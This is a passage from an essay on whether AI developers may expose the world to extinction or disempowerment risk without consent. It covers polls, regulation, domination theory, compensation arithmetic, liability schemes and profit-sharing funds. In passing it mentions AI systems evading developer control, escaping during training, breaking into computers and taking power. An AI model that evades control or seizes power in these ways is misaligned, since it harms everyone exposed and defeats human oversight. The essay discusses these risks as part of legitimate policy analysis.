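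The *Statement on Superintelligence*, published by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute in October 2025, makes a similar demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in". Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former strategist for Donald Trump, among the first supporters. Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and five Nobel laureates also signed, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026). By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

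In 2023 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all signed a statement about the danger of extinction from AI. According to *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, every chief executive of an American frontier AI company had the chance to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. One employee of a leading company reportedly would have signed but feared the effect on his career. A chief executive could oppose a ban for honest reasons, such as a belief that other countries would ignore it. Still, the executives who signed in 2023 publicly acknowledged the danger but have not accepted the condition that the public agree to it.

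Carlsmith, who thinks that no private company should be able to impose this risk, had not signed either when a reader asked him about it in late 2025. He had hesitated over the clause about public buy-in because he wanted to work out what kind of public support a technology should need if it is otherwise safe, especially if the clause asks for more than ordinary democratic decision-making. He said he might still sign, and that he supported the right kind of global prohibition until people understood far better how to build superintelligence safely.

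His hesitation is reasonable. Governments did not require strong public support before companies could sell tractors or build the internet, though both destroyed many jobs. If scientists had shown that superintelligence was safe and a parliament had approved it, it is unclear why 45% of the public should be able to block it. The clause is easier to defend while some danger remains, since scientists can estimate a risk but have no special authority to accept it for other people. It also has a purpose when the system is perfectly controlled, because the few people who control it might disempower everyone else.

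Häggström says genuine authorisation would require democratic elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaigns and an electorate well informed about it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition held.

Voters had heard much more about AI by the American midterm elections of November 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that the data centres behind AI projects had become a prominent issue in major races. But few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, so a voter who wanted to approve or reject superintelligence had no obvious way to do it.

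### What polls say about superintelligence

Polls are some evidence of whether people would agree, though they cannot replace an election. The survey that accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence asked directly about superhuman AI, and Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* breaks down the answers. A year later Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, asked American voters about companies building "superintelligent AI", which it defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. Mousicos (2026) reports the results in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Two other polls that autumn, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that Ortutay and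 Sanders cover, asked more broadly about the pace of development.

| Poll | Date | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, in Transformer | October 2025 | US adults | 30% say superhuman AI should never be developed, and 34% only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | 30% want US companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47% want them to slow down |
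| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | End of September 2026 | 1,000 registered US voters | 58% oppose companies building superintelligent AI |
| AP-NORC, in Ortutay and Sanders | Released 8 October 2026 | US adults | 64% say AI is developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly |

Surveys by organisations with different interests, asking different questions, found majorities on the same side, which makes it hard for developers to claim that Americans have agreed to the present course. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 61% also thought that people would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI if companies built it. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

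Campaigners have overstated the results, however. Hardin reports that Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have based this on the finding that only 5% supported unregulated development as it stood, but someone can want regulation without opposing the race. Most people in the Quinnipiac poll who wanted a change chose slowing down over stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and are optimistic about its scientific advances.

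Most Americans seem to support AI development only on certain conditions. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. This is close to what Hansson had in mind, since people who dislike the plan on offer can describe one they would accept. But few respondents will have read an argument about extinction, and none of them has to live with the consequences of a survey answer.

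### What governments have authorised

Governments can accept some risks on their citizens' behalf. When a regulator licenses a nuclear power station, residents who object can challenge the licence in court and vote against the government that appointed the regulator. If a government had examined the danger of advanced AI and decided it was worth accepting, developers could cite that decision.

Mousicos wrote in late October 2026 that the United States had passed no federal AI law. A month earlier, President Trump had met the leaders of the main companies, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which contains voluntary commitments. Under it, six companies agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. An auditor can check whether a company keeps its promises, but has no authority to decide how much danger the public should face.

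An executive order of June 2026 also called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the government showed that it had more power than this suggests when it forced two Anthropic models offline that month. It let them return on 1 July, which is the nearest thing to an official authorisation so far. That decision covered two finished models, whereas Hubinger is worried about the danger from their successors.

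Several states have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report serious incidents to the state and to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar rules and a 72-hour deadline for reports. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws help the public learn about the danger, but California's sets no limit on how much risk a company's framework may accept, so a company could publish and follow its framework and still go ahead with a system that its own staff gave a 10% chance of killing everyone.

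The European Union's AI Act is stricter. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them and restrict their access to the market, which effectively lets it refuse consent. But this power applies most clearly to products sold in Europe. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, and a system that escaped during training would do its damage before anyone tried to sell it.

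Developers who follow these rules can fairly say that they obey the law, but not yet that a legislature has considered and accepted their own estimates of catastrophic risk.

### Permission from one country, and permission by silence

Even a clear vote in Congress would leave out most of the world. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, and Americans and EU citizens together are about a tenth. The Future of Life Institute's poll had the same limitation. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, said that AI developers had never asked humanity whether their work was acceptable and that his organisation had, but the poll surveyed only Americans.

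A government gets its authority to accept risks for its citizens from its relationship with them. They can vote it out, and it has to consider their interests. It has no such relationship with people in other countries. International law recognises this limit for pollution. In the 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, were damaging farms across the border in Washington State. The tribunal that settled the dispute in 1941 held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, so Canada's permission for the smelter did not oblige Americans to accept the damage.

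The tribunal also required clear and convincing evidence of the injury, which helps the developers' case because nobody has such evidence about a catastrophe that has not happened. But this rule only determines when one state can hold another legally responsible, so it doesn't make Canada's permission count as an American farmer's consent.

A government that has had years to forbid AI developers' work, and has not done so, has left that work legal. Developers could also argue that this amounts to public authorisation, but legislatures fail to act for many reasons, including lobbying, deadlock and ignorance. American law allowed leaded petrol for decades while it damaged children's brains, and nobody would say that the children had consented or that Congress had weighed their health and decided to sacrifice it.

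A government's failure to limit AI counts for more as authorisation when it has considered a limit and rejected it. Trump has opposed slowing AI down because he fears that China would gain an advantage. He is an elected president, so his refusal carries some democratic authority, although 67% of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of his handling of AI. At most, Americans have decided for themselves to keep racing. It would be odd for a developer to cite that decision as permission from people in other countries, whom the policy is meant to outcompete.

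### Power without a check

If the danger is much smaller than Hubinger thinks, or if superintelligence arrives safely, objections to the size of the risk would weaken. People could still object that a few companies had been able to decide, without asking anyone, whether to expose everyone else to it. This is a complaint about what philosophers call domination, in which one person has the power to decide another's fate and nothing effectively checks that power.

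The idea comes from republican political theory, which is unrelated to the American party. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. Republicans such as Philip Pettit conclude that the slave is unfree even if the chance of interference is tiny, because he can do as he likes only while the master lets him.

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) applies this idea to risk. One of its cases is Chandler, Arizona, where residents threw rocks at self-driving cars being tested on their streets in 2018 and slashed the cars' tyres. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." The cars never injured the boy and were perhaps safer than human drivers, but her complaint was about who had decided to test them there.

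On this account, a risk is dominating when three conditions hold: the people who impose it have power over those exposed, those exposed depend on their decisions and cannot easily escape, and the power is arbitrary. Power is arbitrary when the people subject to it do not control how it is used. In the clearest cases, those who hold it can act as they please without serious penalty. All three conditions are matters of degree.

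AI developers fit the description closely. A chief executive can start training a more capable system, and people in other countries can neither prevent it nor escape the risk by moving. Maheshwari and Nyholm consider the objection that the wrong in such cases lies in a relationship that already existed, such as an employer's power over a cleaner. That objection has little force here, because OpenAI's only relationship with most of the people it might endanger is its power to expose them to the risk.

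A more serious objection is that the account condemns too much. People playing frisbee in a park put strangers at slight risk without asking, and so do drivers. Maheshwari and Nyholm answer that domination always counts against imposing a risk, but that other considerations, such as the value of letting people drive, often outweigh it. This is sensible, but it means that domination alone cannot prove that AI companies act wrongly, because developers can still argue that the benefits are great enough.

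The complaint of domination also depends on the developers actually having power over people's lives. If LeCun is right that language models will never become dangerous enough to kill everyone, then Altman has no power of life and death over humanity, just as a man with a toy gun has none over the people he points it at. The complaint holds even if catastrophe is unlikely, as long as it is possible. It would also hold if the companies had such power and superintelligence turned out well, because everyone would still have been in the position of a slave whose master happened to be kind.

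The theory is harder to apply to children, because Pettit meant it for relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept that endangering a baby may be wrong for some other reason, such as a failure of care. So the child with 80 years ahead of her may have no complaint of domination yet, though she can object to the danger itself. If people become permanently disempowered before she grows up, she will never get the independence that the theory protects.

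### Whether regulation is a check

Developers can reply that they differ from slave owners because laws constrain them. Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) explain why this could be a good defence. They apply Hansson's three roles to everyone who affects an AI system or is affected by it. People who face a risk depend on whoever decides about it, but this dependence becomes domination only if nothing limits the decision-maker. Laws, professional duties and accountability can all supply limits. For example, a surgical patient depends on the company whose AI designed the surgeon's tool, but the company is accountable for how well the tool works.

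They also use the example of robotaxis. Passengers are not dominated, because they chose the ride and the company is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers are dominated, because they can keep the cars off their roads only by campaigning for a ban, and only traffic law limits what the company decides. AI subscribers are like the passengers when a chatbot has ordinary faults, but they are like the pedestrians when the risk is extinction, since cancelling a subscription would not protect them.

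The reply that regulation checks the companies is partly true. The American government has forced models offline, the European Commission can restrict sales, and California can penalise a company that ignores its own framework. Developers subject to these laws dominate others less than unregulated developers would.

But the people of Chandler lived under a regulator too. Maheshwari and Nyholm note that companies moved their tests from California to Arizona to avoid stricter rules, and that Arizona approved the tests without any duty to consult residents. State policy reflected the economic interests of the state and the companies. Regulation protects people from domination only if they have some control over the regulator or can at least contest its decisions. An American official who halts a model for reasons of national security may make people in Bolivia safer, but those people then depend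 on the official's goodwill as well as the company's.

Penalties are also a weak check on the risk of extinction. New York's law allows a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, which is small for a company like Anthropic, worth $1.5 trillion at its listing. Larger fines would deter carelessness that leads to smaller accidents, but no court would exist to impose them after an extinction. An effective check has to work before the catastrophe, and voluntary commitments and incident reports do that poorly.

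A better check would be a public body with the power to refuse permission before a company trains a dangerous system. It would have to publish its reasons and hear objections, including from abroad. Nuclear regulators already do some of this within their own countries. Carlsmith thinks that, ideally, no single government or group of governments would be able to impose such a risk either, though he is unsure this is achievable. A licensing body would still be much better than a chief executive's private decision. It would also limit the reward developers could claim, because a company that may build only what the public permits might keep its profits but would give up much of its control.

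## Compensation for extinction and disempowerment

On Steigleder's account, the hiker who broke into a cabin during a blizzard, with no chance to ask the owner first, did nothing wrong as long as he paid for the window. AI developers have not asked eight billion people for permission either, and they might hope that paying for any harm they cause would make their conduct permissible too. That hope is reasonable for many harms. If a model breaks into a firm's computers, for example, its developer can pay for the repairs. It is much harder to see how anyone could compensate people for extinction or lasting disempowerment, and the obstacles differ between the two.

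### Nozick's rule and its limits

In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked whether people may infringe one another's rights, which he called crossing their boundaries, if they compensate the victims. He thought it would go too far to forbid every crossing that lacked prior consent, because people cause accidents and often nobody can tell beforehand whose consent to seek. These problems seem to favor allowing crossings in general and requiring full compensation afterwards, which he defined as whatever leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

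One of his several objections to allowing everything on these terms concerns the price. Suppose a woman would sell her house for $300,000 or more, and a buyer would pay up to $400,000. If they bargain, they will probably settle on a price in between and share the gain. If the buyer may simply take the house and compensate her, he pays $300,000 and keeps the whole gain. So full compensation is only the lowest price the victim would have accepted. If advanced AI turns out to be as valuable as its developers expect, people who could have bargained over the danger might have demanded much more.

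Nozick also thought a general permission would frighten people. He imagined a stranger who tells you that he may break your arm in the next month, and that he will give you $2,000 if he does and nothing if he doesn't. Someone who broke an arm by accident and then received $2,000 might feel lucky, but few people would feel lucky after the stranger's announcement. Those whose arms he didn't break would have spent a month in fear without compensation.

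Hubinger's statement that people at Anthropic earnestly believe AI could kill all humans is a little like the stranger's announcement. But fear is a weak basis for a complaint against AI companies, because someone who has never heard of Anthropic is not afraid of it. If developers owed people compensation only for their fear, they could reduce what they owe by keeping quiet about the danger.

The rule is even more limited in cases of death. Nozick pointed out that some injuries cannot be compensated, and that a policy of allowing boundary crossings on condition of compensation would not cover them. No sum of money can make a dead person as well off as before. Money can support the victim's family, which is why courts award damages after fatal accidents, but extinction would kill the family too.

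Developers could ask who would compensate them if the public stopped their work. Nozick believed that people who forbid a dangerous activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to the person they stop. For example, a town that bars someone with epilepsy from driving should make up for the disadvantage. He restricted this to activities that people generally engage in and that matter in ordinary life, which excludes playing Russian roulette on others without their consent. He also excluded a manufacturer whose special process endangers the neighbours. A company building superintelligence is closer to the manufacturer than to the driver, so Nozick's principle gives it no claim to compensation for stopping.

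### Compensation as a condition of taking the risk

Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, examines whether risky activities can be justified to the people they hurt if nobody compensates them afterwards. His main case is an Amish farmer called Jeb, who never flies but lives under a busy flight path. Debris from a plane hits him in his field, and he loses an arm. Ten million people live under such paths, and each has a one in a million chance of an injury like Jeb's over a lifetime.

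Endörfer compares two ways for an airline fund to compensate ten million people who each have a one in a million chance of being hit by debris. The fund could pay $500,000, enough to make up for the injury, to each person who is hit, or it could pay everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing more. Both schemes have the same expected value for each person. An ex ante contractualist, who judges the schemes by people's prospects beforehand, therefore has no reason to prefer the first, and would have to prefer the second if the advance payment rose to a dollar. Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already received his dollar.

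He therefore favours the ex post view, which judges a practice by the burdens it is expected to leave people with. Jeb's burden is far heavier than a traveller's disappointment at staying at home, so without compensation he could reasonably reject a principle that allows flying. Compensation of $500,000 reduces his burden enough to make flying acceptable. On this view, a company may run a risk that will foreseeably cause severe injuries only if it can compensate the victims, and the money must reach them.

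Compensation does not make every risk acceptable, however. Endörfer imagines a man who loads five bullets into a six-chambered gun, aims at a stranger's legs, pulls the trigger once, and compensates the stranger for any wound. Almost anyone would reject a rule that allowed this, no matter how generous the payment, because of how it treats the stranger. Developing AI differs from shooting at someone, but a company that treated compensation as a fee for endangering people without consulting them would face part of the same objection.

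Endörfer agrees with Nozick that nobody can compensate a person for death. His ex post contractualism forbids a practice that is almost certain to kill someone if nobody would lose anything comparable by giving it up. He makes an exception for practices that save more lives than they take. For example, ambulances may run red lights in emergencies, although they sometimes kill pedestrians, because more patients would die if they had to stop.

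His veto does not apply directly to the extinction gamble, because it requires a probability close to one that somebody will die, and a single venture with a 1% chance of killing everyone falls far below that. So his argument does not prove that building advanced AI is wrong. But it does mean that developers cannot use the airlines' best defence, that they will compensate anyone they hurt.

### Payment afterwards

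Extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so a developer could promise any sum for it without ever having to pay.

After disempowerment, the people who owe compensation and the people owed it might both still exist. Suppose a few people who direct advanced AI come to control the economy, the police and the armed forces. They could easily afford to compensate everyone else, and might do so with free housing and excellent medical care. Some people might prefer that life to their previous one, and by Nozick's definition they would then be fully compensated.

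Disempowered people could not enforce their compensation. A creditor can sue, and a citizen can vote for a party that promises to raise pensions, but disempowered people would have lost these means of pressing a claim. Their payments would depend on the rulers' goodwill, and if the rulers cut the payments in half, the recipients could only ask them to reconsider.

When Britain abolished slavery in most of its colonies in the 1830s, Parliament voted to pay £20 million in compensation to the slave owners. The people they had enslaved received nothing and had to keep working for their former owners for several years as "apprentices". The money went to those who had influence in Parliament, although the enslaved people had by far the stronger claim.

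If people recovered the power to enforce a debt, their disempowerment would have ended, and they could demand compensation for the years they had lost. That would be worth a great deal to them. But people fear lasting disempowerment, which would leave them unable to enforce the debt.

If AI systems rather than people held power, it would be unclear even who owed compensation. The developers might be as powerless as everyone else, and suing them would hardly be possible if their company was ruined and people no longer controlled the courts.

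### What a 1% risk of death would cost in advance

Since payment afterwards fails, developers would have to pay beforehand. Governments already put a price on small risks of death. When American officials decide whether a safer road junction is worth building, they use the "value of a statistical life", which the Department of Transportation has recently set at a little over $13 million. Economists derive this figure from the extra pay people want for slightly more dangerous jobs, so it doesn't mean that anyone would sell their life for that sum. If workers ask for an extra $1,300 a year to accept an additional 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, then 10,000 of them together receive $13 million for one expected death.

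For AI, the payment to each person is the chance of death multiplied by $13 million, and the total is that payment multiplied by eight billion people.

| Chance of death | Payment per person | Total for eight billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $13 | $104 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $1,300 | $10.4 trillion |
| 1% | $130,000 | $1,040 trillion |
| 10% | $1.3 million | $10,400 trillion |

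The world produces somewhat more than $100 trillion of goods and services a year, so the fair price of a 1% risk would be about nine years of world output. The last row uses the lowest figure consistent with Hubinger's estimate.

The American figure is too high for the rest of the world, since people with lower incomes accept less money for the same danger. Average income worldwide is roughly a sixth of the American level, and if the value of a statistical life falls in proportion, compensation for a 1% risk comes to about $22,000 a person. Many people will dislike paying Bolivians less than Californians for the same risk, although $22,000 would buy more in Bolivia. Even at that rate, compensating everyone would cost more than $170 trillion, which is more than the world produces in a year.

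No AI company has nearly this much money. If Anthropic were split equally among everyone, each person would get about $190, which at the American rate would compensate them for only a 1 in 70,000 chance of death. The company could therefore afford to compensate people if the risk were as small as some sceptics think, but not if it were as large as its own staff think.

### Why the official price may be wrong for extinction

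The table assumes that compensation rises in proportion to risk. This works for small risks, but people demand more per unit of risk as the risk grows. Someone who takes $1,300 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death won't necessarily take $13 million for certain death, and most people would refuse any price. A 1% chance of death is far above the risks in the jobs that economists study. The true price is probably higher than the table suggests, though nobody has good evidence of how much higher.

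Some official estimates also rely on what people say they would pay to avoid a danger, and nobody can pay more than they have. A poor farmer might offer $50 to remove a risk but demand $50,000 before letting a stranger impose it on her. When a company wants to introduce a new danger, the second figure is the relevant one, because the company is asking her to give up safety she already has.

The official price is also based on the assumption that everyone else survives. A miner who accepts dangerous work knows that if he dies, his wages will have helped his children, and they will remember him. In an extinction, the children die too, and any unspent money is worthless. Parents might ask for far more money to accept a 1% chance of extinction than a 1% chance of dying while their children survive.

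People who would have been born later cannot be paid in advance. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who never exists can have a complaint, so this may not increase the compensation owed. But many people alive today care whether humanity continues, and they would also have to be compensated for the loss of its future.

The largest difficulty is that money only helps if there is something to buy. A government can compensate the neighbours of a new airport because they spend the money on things other people produce. If everyone on Earth received $130,000 at once, there would be no more houses or food than before, and prices would rise. Developers could give people a real benefit only by handing over assets or producing more, and their assets are worth a tiny fraction of the compensation required.

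Even a sufficient payment would not amount to agreement. Workers can turn down dangerous jobs, and their refusals push wages up. A farmer who found $130,000 in her bank account, with a note explaining that she now faced a 1% chance of death, would have had no opportunity to refuse.

Disempowerment is even harder to price, because nobody has studied what compensation people would accept for it. It could also make the compensation worthless, since savings and shares are useful only while courts protect property, and people might lose control of the courts. It would be more useful to give people a share of control over the technology in advance, such as a vote on whether a company may train its next model, while that vote could still prevent the loss.

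### Making developers pay for accidents

Most AI accidents will not kill everyone, and the law can make developers pay for those that don't. The prospect of a lawsuit also gives a company a reason to be careful, but that incentive stops growing once damages exceed what the company can pay. At $13 million a life, the $131 billion Anthropic still held before its listing would pay for about 10,000 deaths, and limited liability protects its shareholders' other assets.

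Insurance normally fills part of this gap. Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, reported that Anthropic's current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that, according to the filing, insurers may lack both the capacity and the expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident. Knight would have called this uncertainty, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate their probability. A single catastrophe could also affect every policyholder at once.

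Anthropic's insurance has fallen short in much more ordinary circumstances. Sellers (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that its policies did not fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. The company could afford the difference. Sellers also pointed out its uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Anthropic can keep these promises only as far as it is able to pay.

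The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a way round the problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts can never award damages for an extinction, so he would have them charge for the danger of one when a related but survivable accident occurs. They would do this through punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's own loss. Suppose a careless practice has a probability p of causing an uncompensable disaster with losses H, and a probability q of causing a smaller accident that ends up in court. To make the company face the full expected cost, the court would add damages of

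D = pH/q.

With a one in a million chance of extinction, the expected harm (pH) is $104 billion, as in the table. If the same carelessness has a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident, the added damages would be $1.04 trillion. Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, giving insurers a reason to inspect them and charge reckless companies more. Companies would then pay for some of the risk before any disaster, which ordinary liability cannot achieve for extinction.

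The break-ins of July 2026 look like the sort of accident Weil had in mind. Ordinary damages for Hugging Face might cover little more than repairs and staff time, which would give OpenAI little reason to change. Under Weil's scheme, a court would also consider how likely the same failure was to cause unrecoverable harm.

A court would find it hard to estimate p. Hubinger and LeCun could both testify as experts, and their estimates might differ by a factor of thousands. The American Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages. It held in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the victim's own loss would be constitutional, and in 2007 that juries may not punish a company for harm to people outside the case. Legislatures could perhaps get around some of these limits with a new law. If p is really 1%, the formula gives damages of $10,400 trillion, so the company would go bankrupt and the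 incentive would again stop growing.

The scheme is better at deterring companies than at compensating people. The $1.04 trillion would go to whoever was harmed in the smaller accident. The billions of others who faced the risk of extinction would receive no money, but they would gain some safety, which most would probably prefer to a payment.

### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power raised a similar problem in the 1950s, when insurers would not cover the worst possible reactor accident and companies would not build reactors without cover. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act. Today each American reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that amount and commits Congress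 to consider what else to do for the victims.

The arrangement has advantages for the public. Victims of a serious accident can rely on money that already exists or that solvent companies have promised, without having to prove that the operator was careless. Because all the owners pay for one owner's accident, each has a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, partly because it considered an assured fund a reasonable substitute for the right to sue a single utility that might go bankrupt.

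The cap also shifts the risk of damages above $16 billion from the companies to the public, which subsidizes building reactors. In return, Americans got a regulator that licenses every reactor and can shut it down. They had also elected the Congress that approved this arrangement.

A similar fund for AI would help after survivable accidents, and a handful of very rich companies could afford one much larger than $16 billion. But capping developers' liability without licensing them would give them the subsidy without the control that came with it. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further. It proposed to protect developers of the most capable models from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of damage, provided they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. OpenAI supported the bill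 and Anthropic opposed it.

Developers have a fair argument for some limit on liability. Someone who misuses a general-purpose model can do damage that its maker could not have prevented, and unlimited liability for every such crime might leave only reckless or foreign companies in business. But that justifies excusing careful developers from liability for other people's crimes. The Illinois bill would also have excused a developer whose own merely negligent mistake killed hundreds of people, leaving the victims to bear a loss that the company could afford to pay.

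### Sharing the gains

Developers could also compensate people by giving them part of the profits. Anthropic announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (October 2026). If stockholders approve, the company would commit 5% of its shares to the fund, and its board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. Anthropic gave the example of workers disrupted by AI, and said it had already committed $200 million to studying and addressing that disruption.

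At the listing price, 5% of Anthropic is worth about $75 billion, which would make it one of the largest charitable commitments ever. Shared among everyone alive, it comes to a little over $9 each. By the American government's figure, that would compensate a person for the danger of driving about 60 miles. Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good when its founders' pledges and a scheme that matches employees' donations are included, according to a passage quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026). That would be about $37 a person.

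Anthropic described the fund as a way to pursue its mission, not as compensation for the risk of extinction, so it would be unfair to say that the company tried to pay for that risk and fell short. The comparison matters only if someone cites the fund, or any similar gift, as a reason people outside the company no longer have a complaint.

Even a much larger gift could not answer the complaint. A driver who injures a cyclist owes the cyclist compensation that depends on the injury. He cannot settle that debt by giving a sum of his own choosing to a hospital he likes, although the hospital may do a lot of good with the money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that Anthropic had not yet decided who would benefit or how it would govern the fund. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns. The board decides on any increase, and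 the founders' special share gives them a majority on most stockholder votes. The people at risk have no part in these decisions.

Compensation for a risk should rise with the risk, but Anthropic's fund grows with the company's value. If Anthropic became safer and less profitable, the public would get less. Anthropic's shares would also be worth least after a disaster that ruined the company, when victims would need the money most.

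The danger has to be measured before anyone can pay the right compensation for it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, noted that prospectuses grew out of the railway manias and called for a second prospectus on the risks that AI poses to everyone else. It would not compensate anyone, but it would give outsiders a figure to dispute.

### A public share in the companies

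Politicians and companies have also proposed giving the public a share that does not depend on a developer's generosity. In 2021, Sam Altman suggested that large companies should contribute shares worth 2.5% of their value every year to an American Equity Fund, which would pay every adult in the country, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026). Fortune (2026) describes two newer plans. In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would start with donated shares and could pay citizens directly. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would compel AI companies to transfer 50% of their stock to a public fund, and would give the government voting shares and board seats.

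The compulsory version is popular. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 69% of 1,690 American adults surveyed in June supported the 50% transfer. Support fell to 64% among respondents who read that Sanders was behind it. Without his name, 59% of Republicans were in favour. Stanciuc's *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (2026) sets out the main objections, that the transfer would violate property rights and discourage investment, and that the wording of such questions affects the answers. Respondents were also not asked to give anything up and had no particular reason to think about extinction, so the result mainly shows that Americans want a share of the wealth.

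Fortune reported in June that OpenAI was valued at about $850 billion. At that valuation, half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic would together be worth nearly $1.2 trillion, or roughly $3,500 for each of about 340 million Americans. That would be enough to compensate them for a 1 in 3,800 chance of death, but compensating them for a 1% chance would take $130,000 each.

Unlike the other plans, Sanders's would hand over some control as well as money. Voting shares would let the public's representatives object before a company trained a dangerous system, which would protect against disempowerment better than any dividend. Critics can answer that the plan would also concentrate power over AI in one government. The voluntary plans would leave control unchanged. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a public fund as insurance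 against regulation. If he is right, the fund would give the companies more freedom to impose the risk it was supposed to compensate people for.

All three of these plans would pay Americans. Someone in Bolivia would face the same chance of extinction as someone in Ohio and receive nothing. Anthropic's fund could include Bolivians, since "specific populations" might live anywhere, but the company has not promised that it will. A government could defend spending taxes on its own citizens because those citizens paid the taxes. That defence is much weaker for money meant to compensate people for a danger, since about 96% of those exposed live in other countries.

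A national fund might even leave foreigners worse off. If the American government owned half of Anthropic and OpenAI, it would lose money whenever it stopped one of their models, and voters who received a yearly dividend might resent that. People abroad also depend on that government to restrain the companies, but they would receive no dividend and could not vote.

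## Expected benefits and the argument that someone else would build it

Developers can offer the people they endanger something better than money, because a national fund might pay only Americans, while a cure for Alzheimer's disease could also reach people in Bolivia. They can argue that advanced AI will probably save many more lives than it takes, including those of people who never agreed to the risk. They can also argue that if they stopped, someone less careful would build it anyway. If either argument is right, developing advanced AI may be permissible even though most people have neither consented to the danger nor been compensated for it.

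### The Faust parameter

In *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of February 2023, Aaronson wrote that he would accept up to a 2% chance of existential catastrophe so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He called this figure his Faust parameter, a term people now use more broadly. Aaronson was working on safety at OpenAI at the time, and his examples of such questions included the true quantum theory of gravity and what came before the Big Bang. A physicist might think those answers worth a 2% chance of extinction, but a farmer with no interest in physics would face the same chance of death and benefit very little.

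A few weeks later, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson gave a reason that the farmer could share. He estimated about a 2% chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction, and at least as high a chance that it would play a central part in saving humanity. He thought that even without AI, nuclear war, climate change and other dangers gave the coming century much more than a 2% chance of existential catastrophe.

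Suppose these other threats have a 10% chance of killing everyone over the next hundred years, and that advanced AI would remove them all but has a 5% chance of killing everyone itself. Building it now would halve the total risk. But the other threats add only about one percentage point every ten years. If researchers could use the next ten years to reduce the AI's own risk from 5% to 2%, the total risk of waiting and then building would be about 3%, so waiting would be safer than building now.

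As Häggström warned, a limit like Aaronson's also has to cover the whole series of models and not each release separately. If each release has a probability p of causing extinction, the chance that at least one of n releases does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each release carries an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, the cumulative risk passes one half at the 35th release, because 0.98 to the 35th power is about 0.49. Keeping the total at 2% over 35 releases would require a risk of no more than about 1 in 1,700 per release.

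The calculation treats the releases as independent risks, which is too pessimistic if they all depend on one unknown fact, such as whether present training methods can control a superintelligence. Each safe release would then be some evidence that the next will be safe. But that evidence is weak when the next model is much more capable, and Hubinger is worried about those later models.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

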